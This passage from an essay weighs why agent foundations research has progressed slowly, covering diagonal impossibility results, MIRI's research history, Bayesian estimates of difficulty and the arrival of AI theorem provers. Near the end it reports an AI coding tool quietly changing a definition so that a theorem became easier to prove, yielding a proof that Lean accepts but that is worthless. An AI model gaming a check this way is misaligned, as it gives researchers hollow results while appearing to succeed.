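Nobody in these cases recovered exactly what they had hoped for, but in every case except Legg's, somebody later achieved a weaker version. Gentzen did so five years after the corresponding impossibility result, Foster and Vohra after thirteen, and Kripke after about forty. Solomonoff did so after one year, but he had been working independently of Putnam. Researchers in these fields still had plenty to do after the theorems, and Gödel's and Putnam's results helped later researchers choose what to work on.

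Work on prediction has fairly consistently given up either computability or part of the original goal. Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable pattern but is not itself computable. Those who wanted a method that a program could run either limited the patterns it had to learn or, like Foster and Vohra, accepted an easier standard of success. Reflective oracles, like Solomonoff's predictor, keep generality and give up computability. If these precedents are a guide, a computable replacement for reflective oracles will probably cover fewer agents or provide weaker guarantees about them.

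I wouldn't put much weight on the pattern beyond that, because these theorems are famous partly for what came after them. Some others just ended a search. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a method to tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can do this for every such equation, and mathematicians now study particular kinds of equation instead. If that counts as a weaker version of the hope, then so does almost any later work on a subject, and the pattern could hardly fail.

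The cases also overlap because they share a method of proof. A fairer test would take every diagonal theorem published in a few fields over a fixed period, including the forgotten ones, and trace what happened to the goal each was aimed at. I don't know of any such survey.

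## Whether the results explain slow progress

MIRI worked on agency for two decades without producing a general theory of it. Self-reference is one of many possible reasons. In 2021 Wentworth and Garrabrant disagreed about whether MIRI's record even shows that the subject is hard.

Wentworth thought the slow progress showed little about the difficulty of a general theory, because MIRI had seldom aimed directly at one. Proof-based agents were easy to prove things about, but he doubted anyone had meant them as a model of agents in general. He said much the same about the grain-of-truth work. The definition of a logical inductor probably applies to a bacterium, but he didn't expect it to add much to older theorems about consistent choice. *Embedded Agency* came closest, though Garrabrant had started it from problems MIRI was already studying rather than from a survey of real agents. Wentworth's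 own attempts at a general theory had gone well, and he expected fairly fast progress.

Garrabrant replied that MIRI had been studying agency in general all along. He divided its research into three periods, starting in 2001, 2014 and 2017. The people changed almost completely from one period to the next, yet each group ended up studying the same subject. He also cited MIRI's use of proof-based agents as evidence. Researchers who cared about one particular kind of agent, he argued, would have rejected a model so unlike any real agent, but MIRI used it because it was the model they could say the most about.

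Garrabrant then suggested that Wentworth should learn at least as much from MIRI's lack of progress as he would if MIRI had done exactly Wentworth's kind of research for half as long. Garrabrant didn't think this should change Wentworth's views much, since over the previous decade MIRI had averaged only about four researchers whose lack of progress outsiders could observe. Wentworth agreed.

Four researchers working for ten years do 40 years of work, which Garrabrant's rate reduces to 20. How strongly 20 years without success suggests that the problem is hard depends on how much work an easier problem would take. Suppose it is equally likely at the outset that a theory is within reach, with the same chance of success in every year of work, or so hard that 20 years of work would certainly fail. If a theory within reach takes 20 years of work on average, the chance of finding nothing in that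 time is 1/e, or about 0.37, and the probability that the problem is hard rises to 1/1.37, or 73%. If it takes 200 years on average, the chance of finding nothing is about 0.90, and the probability rises only to 52%. Yet a problem that takes 200 years of work is not forbidding, since a university department of 40 people does that much in five years.

All of this concerns whether the problem is hard, not why. We would expect twenty fruitless years if self-reference were preventing progress, but also if nobody had asked a clear question.

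### What the theorems add

Almost any formalism in which agents can describe themselves and act on the description yields a diagonal result of some kind. People who think a deep barrier has slowed progress expect such results, and so do people who blame badly chosen formalisms, so the impossibility results don't show which explanation is right.

Some invented numbers show how little this leaves. Suppose the chance of finding a diagonal result is 0.95 if there is a deep barrier and 0.90 if the formalisms are to blame. Someone who began with even odds should now give the deep barrier a probability of

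0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

Ten such results would bring this to 63% if they were independent. They aren't, because the same method proves them all, and anyone who has seen the first can predict most of the others.

The costs of the known ways around the theorems are better evidence. Suppose the claim "every known way around has a heavy cost" has a probability of 0.8 if there is a deep barrier and 0.4 if there isn't. Learning that the claim is true then moves even odds to

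0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%.

These numbers are also invented, and the 0.4 is the most doubtful. It assumes that somebody would probably have found an easy repair by now if one existed. Since only a handful of people are looking, 0.7 might be more suitable, and the result would then be 53%.

The claim that every repair has a serious drawback may also be false. Users of a reflective oracle give up computability, which is a serious loss by most standards. Fallenstein's proof-based agents give up much less, since they can still delegate a task that has a deadline. If that loss is minor enough, the claim fails, and the original numbers count against a deep barrier. The probability that the claim is false is 0.2 with a deep barrier and 0.6 without one, so a 50% probability of a deep barrier falls to 25%. The argument therefore depends much more on how one judges the repairs than on the theorems.

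### How few people have looked

Some questions seem to have stayed open only because hardly anyone worked on them. Critch, Dennis and Russell published the problem of FairBot against CupodBot in 2022, and it remained open until Duclaux and colleagues solved it in 2026. Their argument is short, and someone would probably have found it sooner if many people had been working on the problem.

Kusum worked on reflective oracles as a fellowship project with two mentors. Besides the bound on learning from incomplete models, she proved that when a model gives only a range for the probability of the next bit, her predictor's forecasts almost surely approach that range. She also constructed a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in its class and nothing outside the class. A newcomer could still find several new theorems about reflective oracles more than ten years after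 they were defined.

Garrabrant had expected the subject to get much more attention in the following decade. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026) recalls that MIRI has since mostly given up on finishing its technical agenda in time. The participant was no longer sure which of the agenda's problems were still open and still mattered.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, answered that more people might not help. He doubts that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter, because few people are willing to leave a hard question unresolved for years while making progress on it. He was talking about all of AI alignment, which includes agency theory. If he is right, counting researchers overstates what a larger field would have achieved. The problem of FairBot and CupodBot doesn't count against him, since he could say it was never one of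 the parts that matter.

### Questions without a precise statement

Another participant in the same discussion thought that many of the field's problems are ill-defined or intractable, and a working mathematician agreed. The example was counterlogicals, claims about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true.

The proof-based agents that take five dollars when they could have ten would need counterlogicals to choose well. They should consider what would happen if they took the ten, but a program's output is a mathematical fact, so they are asking what would follow if some arithmetic had come out differently. In ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood, including that taking the ten leads to disaster. A better answer would need a different standard for what follows, and somebody has to decide what properties that standard should have before anyone can prove anything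 about it. The participant thought that deciding this takes philosophical progress.

People who blame slow progress on vague questions and people who blame it on self-reference may be describing the same problem. AIXI is modeled as separate from its world, and its action is treated as a free choice, so there is no need to define what would follow if its own program had a different output. That question arises once the agent is part of the world and knows its own code. Still, the two diagnoses suggest different remedies. If the problem is a missing definition, a good definition might remove it, but no definition would make a theorem like Löb's false.

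There may also be no single theory of agency to find. *We are confused about agency* compares agency to life, which has a few general principles, such as evolution, and many mechanisms. One critic replied that the flaws in expected utility theory are clues to a better theory, much as problems in physics led to relativity. Another argued that a theory of agents with limited computing power should turn into the existing theory as the limits are relaxed. The researcher who made the comparison with life answered that this only describes what a clean theory would look like if one existed. If none does, the search for one would be slow even without any impossibility results.

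### Theory without experiments

Most sciences correct a bad definition by testing what follows from it. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) explains why he relies almost entirely on mathematics instead, even though he studies something in the real world. He says he has never felt that an experiment was what he needed next, because he already knows plenty about agents but doesn't understand what he knows. He takes the theory of computation as his model, and thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have worked it out in the nineteenth century without inventing the transistor, if they had seen the need.

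In the longest reply, a critic objected that this example reflects selection bias, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that didn't. They suggested that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. The critic also disputed that there is nothing to test, since people and language models are both somewhat agent-like and anyone can run experiments on a language model cheaply. In their view, a theory with no implications for either is unlikely to be right about more powerful agents. Another commenter compared the field to string theory, which physicists also find hard to test.

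Altair answered that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about present systems, but has no theory to test yet. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic. He has worked on the problem for a little over three years and wouldn't be surprised to need a few more. Someone else defended the method by citing examples such as Einstein's thought experiments, and noted that most experiments are forgotten too. A third person reported modest success with a prediction he had made from Solomonoff's theory, that language models would be fairly good at predicting the output of random programs without special training. Apparently they are.

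Altair makes a fair reply but concedes that, until there is a theory to test, nothing outside the researcher's own judgment shows that a definition is wrong. This lack of an outside check is what matters for explaining slow progress. Mathematicians manage without experiments because they can use a proof to check whether they have succeeded, but a proof can't show whether they have defined the right thing.

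A side dispute about Turing suggests what else might do that job. Altair had written that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers. A commenter objected that Turing's 1936 paper answered Hilbert's question in pure mathematics of whether a mechanical method can decide if any given statement follows from given axioms. Altair admitted that he wasn't confident of his version. If the commenter is right, Turing had an advantage that agency theorists lack. To show that no such method exists, he had to define a method exactly, and he could judge his definition partly by whether it settled Hilbert's question.

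### Where agents don't refer to themselves

If self-reference is what holds the theory back, the parts that don't involve it should have advanced faster, and there is some evidence that they have. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about inferring an agent's beliefs from its behavior.

Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one can work. Treatment A cures 90% of the patients who have the condition and nobody else. Treatment B cures 60% of those who don't have it and nobody else. Now give patients the condition with probability α, tell the agent what α is, and raise it gradually from 0. An agent that knows the cure rates will switch from B to A when

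0.9α = 0.6(1 − α), which gives α = 0.4.

An observer who doesn't know what the agent believes can infer it from where the agent switches. A switch at 0.4 shows that the agent considers A one and a half times as effective as B in the patients each can help. Richens and Everitt combine many such tests. They prove that for almost all decision problems of a certain type, if an agent does nearly as well as possible under every local change to its environment, its choices reveal an approximately correct model of cause and effect.

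The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects its score but none of the other variables that the score depends on. The agent can't rewrite itself or build a successor, so the usual difficulties never come up. The theorem also covers only a narrow class of diagrams, not programs in general. The participant who complained about ill-defined problems thought this sort of restriction mattered. Most questions about arbitrary programs are intractable, so computability theorists look for areas with more structure, while agency theorists have been proving things about programs since the work on tiling.

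Wentworth's research, by contrast, suggests that something besides self-reference slows the work down, though two cases don't settle much. He has also put off self-reference, and he chose his problems to reach a general theory directly. By the end of 2025, four years into the five or so he had allowed, he was still looking for the next step.

### What AI provers change

In 2026, it became much less likely that a problem would stay open simply because too few mathematicians had time for it. In August, OpenAI's model Astra solved ten major open problems in mathematics, with proofs in Lean. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, remarks that often the only barrier to a result is asking the right question. Once people knew which problems Astra had solved, they tried them on other models, and two of those models also proved that non-sofic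 groups exist. These are infinite groups that finite sets of permutations can't approximate, and mathematicians had wondered about them since 1999. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), OpenAI later said that Astra had resolved more than 100 further problems, in most areas of mathematics.

Stating a problem precisely doesn't guarantee a solution. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. But Adamczewski and Bloom had chosen the problems partly for their difficulty, from those that people and machines had left unsolved.

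Even Erdős's problems were sometimes ambiguous, according to Quanta Magazine, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, had to work out the most sensible version of each. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved", although people had solved some of them years before.

A few problems in agency theory are precise enough to give to a prover, such as Levine's question about how long the proof of Löb's conclusion must be, and the bound on consistency proofs that would decide the nine remaining games between proof-searching programs. Most of the important questions still need to be made precise. For example, to ask a prover whether players can learn to predict one another without a shared oracle, someone must first decide how large a class of strategies has to be and what counts as sharing. The tiling theorem that Demski and his co-authors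 want for logical inductors isn't ready either, because they haven't settled what counts as an observation when an agent has only been thinking.

AI systems can also help with writing problems down. Levine says that Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems, in eight research agendas, while he was preparing his survey. Precise questions are therefore plentiful, but someone still has to judge which answers would help us understand agency. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal from a mathematician, says that theoretical AI safety is short of good definitions and conjectures more than of proofs. The mathematician would write all the definitions by hand, after seeing an AI coding tool change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Lean would accept the resulting proof because it checks only that the theorem follows from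 the definitions it is given. In a theory of trust, where the dispute is largely about the definition, such a change could go unnoticed and make the theorem worthless.

There seems to be no clear case of an AI prover settling a central problem in the field. The nearest is the game between FairBot and CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues used generative AI in their work, and AI agents wrote most of their Lean code, but writing out a proof for a computer to check is different from having the idea for it. The problem was also precise, concerning two short programs. For less precise work, a theorist who answered the question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026) said that a colleague tries to hand work to a language model about once a day. According to the theorist, the models were good at finding known facts and sometimes combined several into a technical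 proof, but were almost always useless for anything new. When someone later asked whether two newer models, Fable and Sol, were any different, one reply was that AI had sped up coding dramatically but was otherwise still mostly a better search engine. Another was that it was too early to say, though both models were better at what earlier ones already did fairly well.

Provers also let us learn more from attempts to solve an open problem. In 2021 Garrabrant had to estimate how much to learn from the failure of about four people. Repeated failure by strong provers on a precisely stated problem about successors would be much better evidence of difficulty, while a quick proof would suggest that the problem had mainly lacked attention. At $300 each, attempts on 100 problems would cost $30,000, the maximum requested in the Lean proposal. Somebody would first have to write the 100 problems and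 check every definition, and the proposal had attracted no bids.
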